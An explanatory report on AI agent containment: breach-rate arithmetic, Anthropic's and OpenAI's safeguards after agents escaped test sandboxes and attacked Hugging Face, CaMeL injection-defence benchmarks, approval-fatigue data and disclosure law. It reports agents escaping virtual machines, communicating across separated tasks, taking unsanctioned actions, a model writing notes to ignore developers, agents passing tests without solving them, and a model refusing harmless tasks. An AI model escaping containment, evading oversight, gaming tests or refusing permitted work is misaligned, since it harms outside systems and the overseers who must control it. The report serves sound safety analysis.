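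The scores are much less useful for comparing paths. The robot scores about 2.56 million and the bank's agent about 970,000, in no particular unit. The robot's score is 2.65 times as high. The severity and amplification values that the researchers chose account for a factor of 2.64, and the other terms almost cancel out. The ranking therefore reflects those two inputs and hardly depends on the detailed model of controls.

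Karim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't calibrated the scores to actual losses and that they treat the terms in the numerator as independent. In the earlier example, assuming independence turned $1 billion into $110 million. But they insist that overlapping controls need a joint model, which avoids the mistake of multiplying 1% by 1%. The framework doesn't yet cover several agents acting together, so it would suit Anthropic's single-agent incidents better than the attack on Hugging Face.

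### How quickly growth uses up a gain

If the number of runs triples every year, an operator that cuts its breach rate tenfold will have as many breaches as before in about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3). To keep the number of breaches level, it would have to cut the rate by two-thirds every year. The table applies the same growth to other measures, including the $10 million cap, which reduced the expected loss about fiftyfold.

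| Measure | Reduction in expected harm | Time until growth uses it up |
|---|---|---|
| Halving the breach rate | 2 times | About 8 months |
| Cutting the breach rate tenfold | 10 times | 2.1 years |
| Capping each loss at $10 million | About 50 times | 3.6 years |
| Closing a route completely | All harm through that route | Never, if it stays closed |

Actual growth may be faster. Weekly users of Codex rose more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and growth at that pace would offset a tenfold cut in about seven months. If more capable agents also become better at using openings, this would happen sooner.

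Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion about attackers and defenders who both become more capable. In their model, completely removing a dangerous ability from a system protects it however capable attackers become, while detection must be constantly updated to keep up. Their parameters are illustrative, but the reasoning also applies to breaches by agents themselves. A company that takes the live database password away from its coding agent doesn't need to revisit that decision when a better model comes out, whereas a company that relies on a monitor needs to reassess it.

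### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

In April 2026, before the July incidents came to light, Anthropic started a company-wide effort to strengthen security, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says it set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data. But the effort largely missed evaluations, especially those in outside partners' environments, where all four incidents happened. A broad security improvement can leave expected harm almost unchanged if it doesn't cover the riskiest runs.

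After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It stopped higher-risk training exercises for several weeks, moved high-risk sandboxes to stronger isolation, and added the monitor that blocks an action and ends the test. These changes affect three of the five factors. The pauses temporarily cut the number of runs with risky access, the stronger isolation lowers the chance of an opening, and the monitor lowers the chance that nothing stops the agent.

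The evidence that these measures worked comes mostly from replays and simulations. Anthropic found that the filters on its recent public models would have flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three main incidents, many of them before the model reached the internet. A single flag is enough to end a session. That is reassuring for customers, but hacking tests run without these filters, so the improvement there has to come from isolation, the new monitor and the models themselves.

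Newer models behave better on average. Serious harm in the simulated hacking exercise fell from about 80% of runs to about 30%. Anthropic also replayed the moments just before the real attacks and let each model choose the next step. The table shows roughly how often each model held back.

| Replayed incident | Model originally involved | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
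| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | Just under 50% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 does better than the original model in all three incidents. Opus 5 is perfect in one but no better than the original in another, so an operator that tested it only on the first of these would have badly overestimated it. Each replay covers a single step, and another model produced the steps before it, so the replays are a rough guide to how either model would behave over a whole run.

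Besides its two layers of network isolation, OpenAI says that since the Hugging Face attack it now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, has expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning, and is adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. It is also building tools to shut down every run of a particular kind at once, and to end a test automatically if the staff on call don't respond.

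OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop the test if someone had acted on the alert, but the responders to the June alert did not act. The new 30-minute rule for pausing a test may therefore matter as much as the monitoring. Both were introduced after the attack, so it is unknown how well they would work against an unfamiliar one.

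OpenAI also reduced its exposure by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks for rewards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones.

The most informative test came in October, when OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes agents that escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be separate. These results are evidence against relying on any single layer of defence, and for searching for flaws before they show up in ordinary runs. OpenAI resumed frontier training with stronger defences,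 including offline environments that have no internet connection instead of a filtered one.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a combination of alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the July attack had shown that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

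Neither company has published breach rates from both before and after its changes. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the earlier rate was about one run in 23,501. To show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen at least tenfold, the company would need about 705,000 independent runs without a breach, five times as many as it reviewed in July.

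## What do containment and oversight cost in usefulness?

Anthropic and OpenAI paused tests and training to strengthen their safeguards, but most safeguards also take up people's time or limit what an agent can do for as long as they are in use. If the shop's coding agent holds the live database password, it can correct a customer's order in seconds, but it can also wipe every order. If the programmer approves each command, the risk falls, but the approvals fill the programmer's day. If the agent has one folder and no network, it needs little supervision, but it can't correct the order at all. An operator can usually have only two of the three things it wants: wide access, little supervision and a low risk of serious breaches.

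Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same trade-off in Claude Code. The sandbox is safe, but users have to configure it for each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Switching off all permission checks takes no upkeep but gives no protection, and approval prompts fall between the two.

### Tasks lost to a safer design

Several research groups have measured how much usefulness agents lose under CaMeL, the design that sets an agent's steps before the agent reads strangers' text. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with and without CaMeL. They then repeated the tasks with malicious instructions planted in the material.

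| Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0% |

Most of the lost tasks needed a step that the agent could learn about only by reading something first. Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks it didn't refuse, its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

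The strongest models lose less usefulness under CaMeL, but they also have less security to gain from it. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the fixed test set without CaMeL, though attacks adapted to the model might have succeeded.

These teams ran CaMeL without its policies on who may receive what, so a full installation would probably reduce usefulness more. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran GPT-5.2 under CaMeL on 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 66.7% with the policies off and 37.5% with them on, though with so few tasks either figure could be wrong by more than 20 percentage points.

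CaMeL also takes more time and computing. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that tasks run on Qwen3-max took an average of 81.7 seconds with CaMeL and 6.31 seconds with no defense. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested 15 mostly small open models. With CaMeL, average use rose from 28,000 to 93,700 tokens per task. The share of tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 24.9%, often because the model couldn't write a program that ran. The paper's own design lets an agent change only things that the user named in the request. None of 13,935 attacks on it succeeded, and it used less than a fifth of CaMeL's tokens, but it completed only 28.1% of tasks.

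Whether CaMeL is worth using depends on how common attacks are. With GPT-4.1, it loses about 40 of every 100 tasks and stops about 36 of every 100 attacks. If one task in 10,000 contains an attack, the operator gives up about 11,300 completed tasks for each attack stopped. At $5 per completed task, CaMeL pays for itself only if a successful attack does more than about $57,000 of damage. If one task in 100 contains an attack, that threshold falls to about $570.

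### When people approve everything

People tire of approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% the company reported earlier. Most requests are harmless, so even a careful user would approve most of them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans but approve single commands without reading them closely.

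Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. Auto mode, which has a second model check each risky action, caught 89%.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

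Adding a human reviewer to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. People guarding their own customers' data would probably do better, but users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission prompts disabled. Anthropic was also comparing the testers with a product it sells.

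If people spent one minute checking one action in each of a billion runs a year, the work would take 16.7 million hours, or about 8,300 people working full time. At $30 an hour, it would cost $500 million, or 50 cents a run.

These reviewers would catch almost nothing if they picked the actions at random. Suppose each run has 1,000 actions, and 1,000 runs a year contain a breach consisting of one harmful action. The reviewers would see about one harmful action a year and, at the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, would catch about one every seven years. If software always showed them the most dangerous action in each run, they would catch about 136 breaches a year. Auto mode would catch about 890 at its catch rate in the experiment.

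That rate may not hold elsewhere. The table gives Anthropic's published figures for auto mode.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' real work | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% of 1,000 | – |
| Commands shown to the paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | – |
| Apollo Research's invented attacks, after improvements | 7% | – |

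The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true figure could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate, which BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports as 81%. The rate was higher partly because auto mode doesn't check edits to project files.

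Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Business users who adopted auto mode also produce about 25% more pull requests, although early adopters may already have been more productive.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is a much better use of their attention. If one run in 10,000 makes such a change, a billion runs need 100,000 reviews. At ten minutes each, that is about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for eight people instead of 8,300.

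### Safe tests and realistic tests

An agent in a sealed test can't harm strangers, but it also can't look up documentation, install current software or encounter the unpredictable material it would find in real use. The test may therefore understate what the agent can do. It may also be obviously artificial, which can change how the agent behaves.

After its July incidents, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds to tests against its risks. In UK AISI's hacking exercise, agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8% of runs. A sealed test would have prevented those actions, but the institute wouldn't have learned that its agents were prone to them.

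One compromise is to do most runs offline and only a few online. At the rate in Anthropic's July review, about one attack in 23,500 runs, 1,000 online runs would have a 4% chance of at least one attack on a real system. At the institute's rate, about 80 of those 1,000 runs would include unsanctioned actions. Testers can't know beforehand which rate applies to a new model, so they need to watch the first online runs live and be ready to stop them.

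### How much access is worth its risk

An operator should widen an agent's access as long as the added benefit exceeds the added expected harm plus the added cost of supervision.

| Access | Value of the work per year | Expected harm per year | Value minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One folder | $5.0 million | $0.1 million | $4.9 million |
| Plus a package server | $8.0 million | $0.5 million | $7.5 million |
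| Plus the open internet | $9.0 million | $1.2 million | $7.8 million |
| Plus the live database | $9.5 million | $3.0 million | $6.5 million |

The operator should allow internet access but not access to the live database, because database access adds $0.5 million of value and $1.8 million of harm. Even with database access, the agent's work is worth far more than the harm it does, so looking only at the totals would be misleading.

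Better oversight can justify wider access. Suppose a check on database commands costs $100,000 a year and prevents 80% of the added harm. Access to the database then adds $500,000 of value, against $360,000 of remaining harm and $100,000 for the check, so it is narrowly worth allowing.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of harm. If the internet connection did 50% more harm than the operator expected, it would no longer be worth having, and estimates of breach rates are often off by much more than that. The rule also treats a guaranteed loss of $1 million as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion. Losing $1 billion would bankrupt many companies, so an operator needs a separate limit on the worst-case loss.

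### When other people bear the harm

A developer that counts only its own losses will allow too much access. Suppose wider access earns it $10 million but causes expected harm of $4 million to the developer and $12 million to everyone else. The developer has reason to widen access because it comes out $6 million ahead, even though society as a whole loses $6 million.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models this problem for a whole economy. Firms buy computing capacity for AI agents, which divert some of it from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Diversion can also cause a loss that hits every firm. The probability of that loss is

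q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where X is the total diversion across all firms and ξ (the Greek letter xi) measures how dangerous each unit of it is. This has the same form as the chance of at least one breach, with ξX in place of Np.

Each firm is too small to noticeably change the chance of the shared loss, so its owner treats that chance as fixed and buys capacity until another unit would cost more than it earns. When all the owners do this, total diversion rises and the shared loss becomes more likely. That lowers the expected reward for useful work, so the agents divert more. The expansion also pushes up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and adds to the diversion. In Pinter's numerical example, human welfare would be highest with about 14% less capacity than firms choose to install.

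With two industries, the result can reverse. More capacity in one industry can make the other industry's products scarcer and more valuable, which draws that industry's agents back to useful work. Pinter constructs a case where firms invest too little in one industry for this reason. The model therefore gives some reason to doubt that developers will choose the right level of capacity on their own, but little reason to limit capacity everywhere.

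Pinter models capacity rather than access, and uses illustrative parameters. But the same incentive applies to access, because the developer keeps the profit and bears only part of the harm. Damages, fines or compulsory insurance could make developers bear more of the harm. California's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks civil penalties and would have this effect if it succeeded.

### Setting an acceptable risk

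Regulators in other industries often set a limit on risk in advance. Under American and European guidance for airliners, for example, any failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

A limit on crashes per flight hour allows more crashes as people fly more. In 1997, a White House commission on aviation safety cited a Boeing projection that an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015 unless the accident rate fell. The commission called for cutting the fatal accident rate by a factor of five within ten years.

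Nuclear regulators count reactor-years, each of which is one reactor operating for a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years and one large early release of radiation in 100,000, so the benchmark is stricter for the worse outcome. At the first benchmark, 400 reactors would average one case of core damage every 25 years, and 800 would average one every 12.5 years.

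Over roughly 20,000 reactor-years, at least five power reactors worldwide have suffered core damage, compared with the roughly two that the benchmark implies. Three of the five were at Fukushima, where a single tsunami disabled them all, so a limit for each reactor is a poor guide to how many can fail together.

For AI agents, the choice between a limit per run and a limit per year matters more because use is growing so fast.

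| Runs per year | Breaches permitted at one in a billion runs | Breach rate needed to average one breach a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | One in 1 billion |
| 10 billion | 10 | One in 10 billion |
| 100 billion | 100 | One in 100 billion |

A limit on the breach rate per run suits a customer deciding whether to use an agent, since the customer's own risk doesn't depend on how many other people use it. The public's risk grows with total use, so a yearly limit on breaches across all runs protects the public better. But as use grows, a yearly limit requires a lower breach rate per run, and somebody has to divide the limit among companies. If ten companies of equal size share a limit of one breach a year, each can have only one every ten years.

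A worst-case limit, such as a cap on how many customer records agents can reach, doesn't require anyone to know the breach rate. An auditor can check it by examining the system's design. But it permits any number of small breaches, so it works best alongside a yearly limit.

### What companies have to disclose

Nobody can check a limit on breaches without knowing how many runs there were. To make a rate meaningful, a company also has to say what it counted as a breach, what the agents were doing, what they could access and which safeguards were on. It should report both the number of runs with a breach and the number of incidents, and estimate what share of breaches its search would find.

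Anthropic's July disclosure gave most of this, including the number of runs, but didn't estimate how many breaches the search had missed.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools for investigators. These records help explain why an incident happened, but they can't show how often such incidents happen unless they also cover runs where nothing went wrong.

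In September 2026, OpenAI published a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of concerning behaviour. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a case, and that staff who think the company is wrong to withhold one can take it to senior leaders. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which often involve other organisations, take longer.

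Fried and Sabin don't mention any requirement to report the number of runs. In one of the six cases, a model wrote summaries of its own work that included instructions to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries, but the article doesn't give the number it searched.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. OpenAI has signed the code of practice that sets out how to comply. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives the code's deadlines as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm, counted from when the company becomes aware of it. Reports under the code cover the harm, the chain of events and the cause, and can include data on near misses, but they don't have to give the number of runs.

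California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly, and state whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to give the number of runs. The act also covers few breaches, because losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground.

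Both laws start from individual incidents, so even perfect compliance would produce only a list of serious cases, not a breach rate. A yearly total of runs, broken down by type of task and level of access, would provide much of the missing information. Developers probably have much of this data already, because they bill most customers by use.
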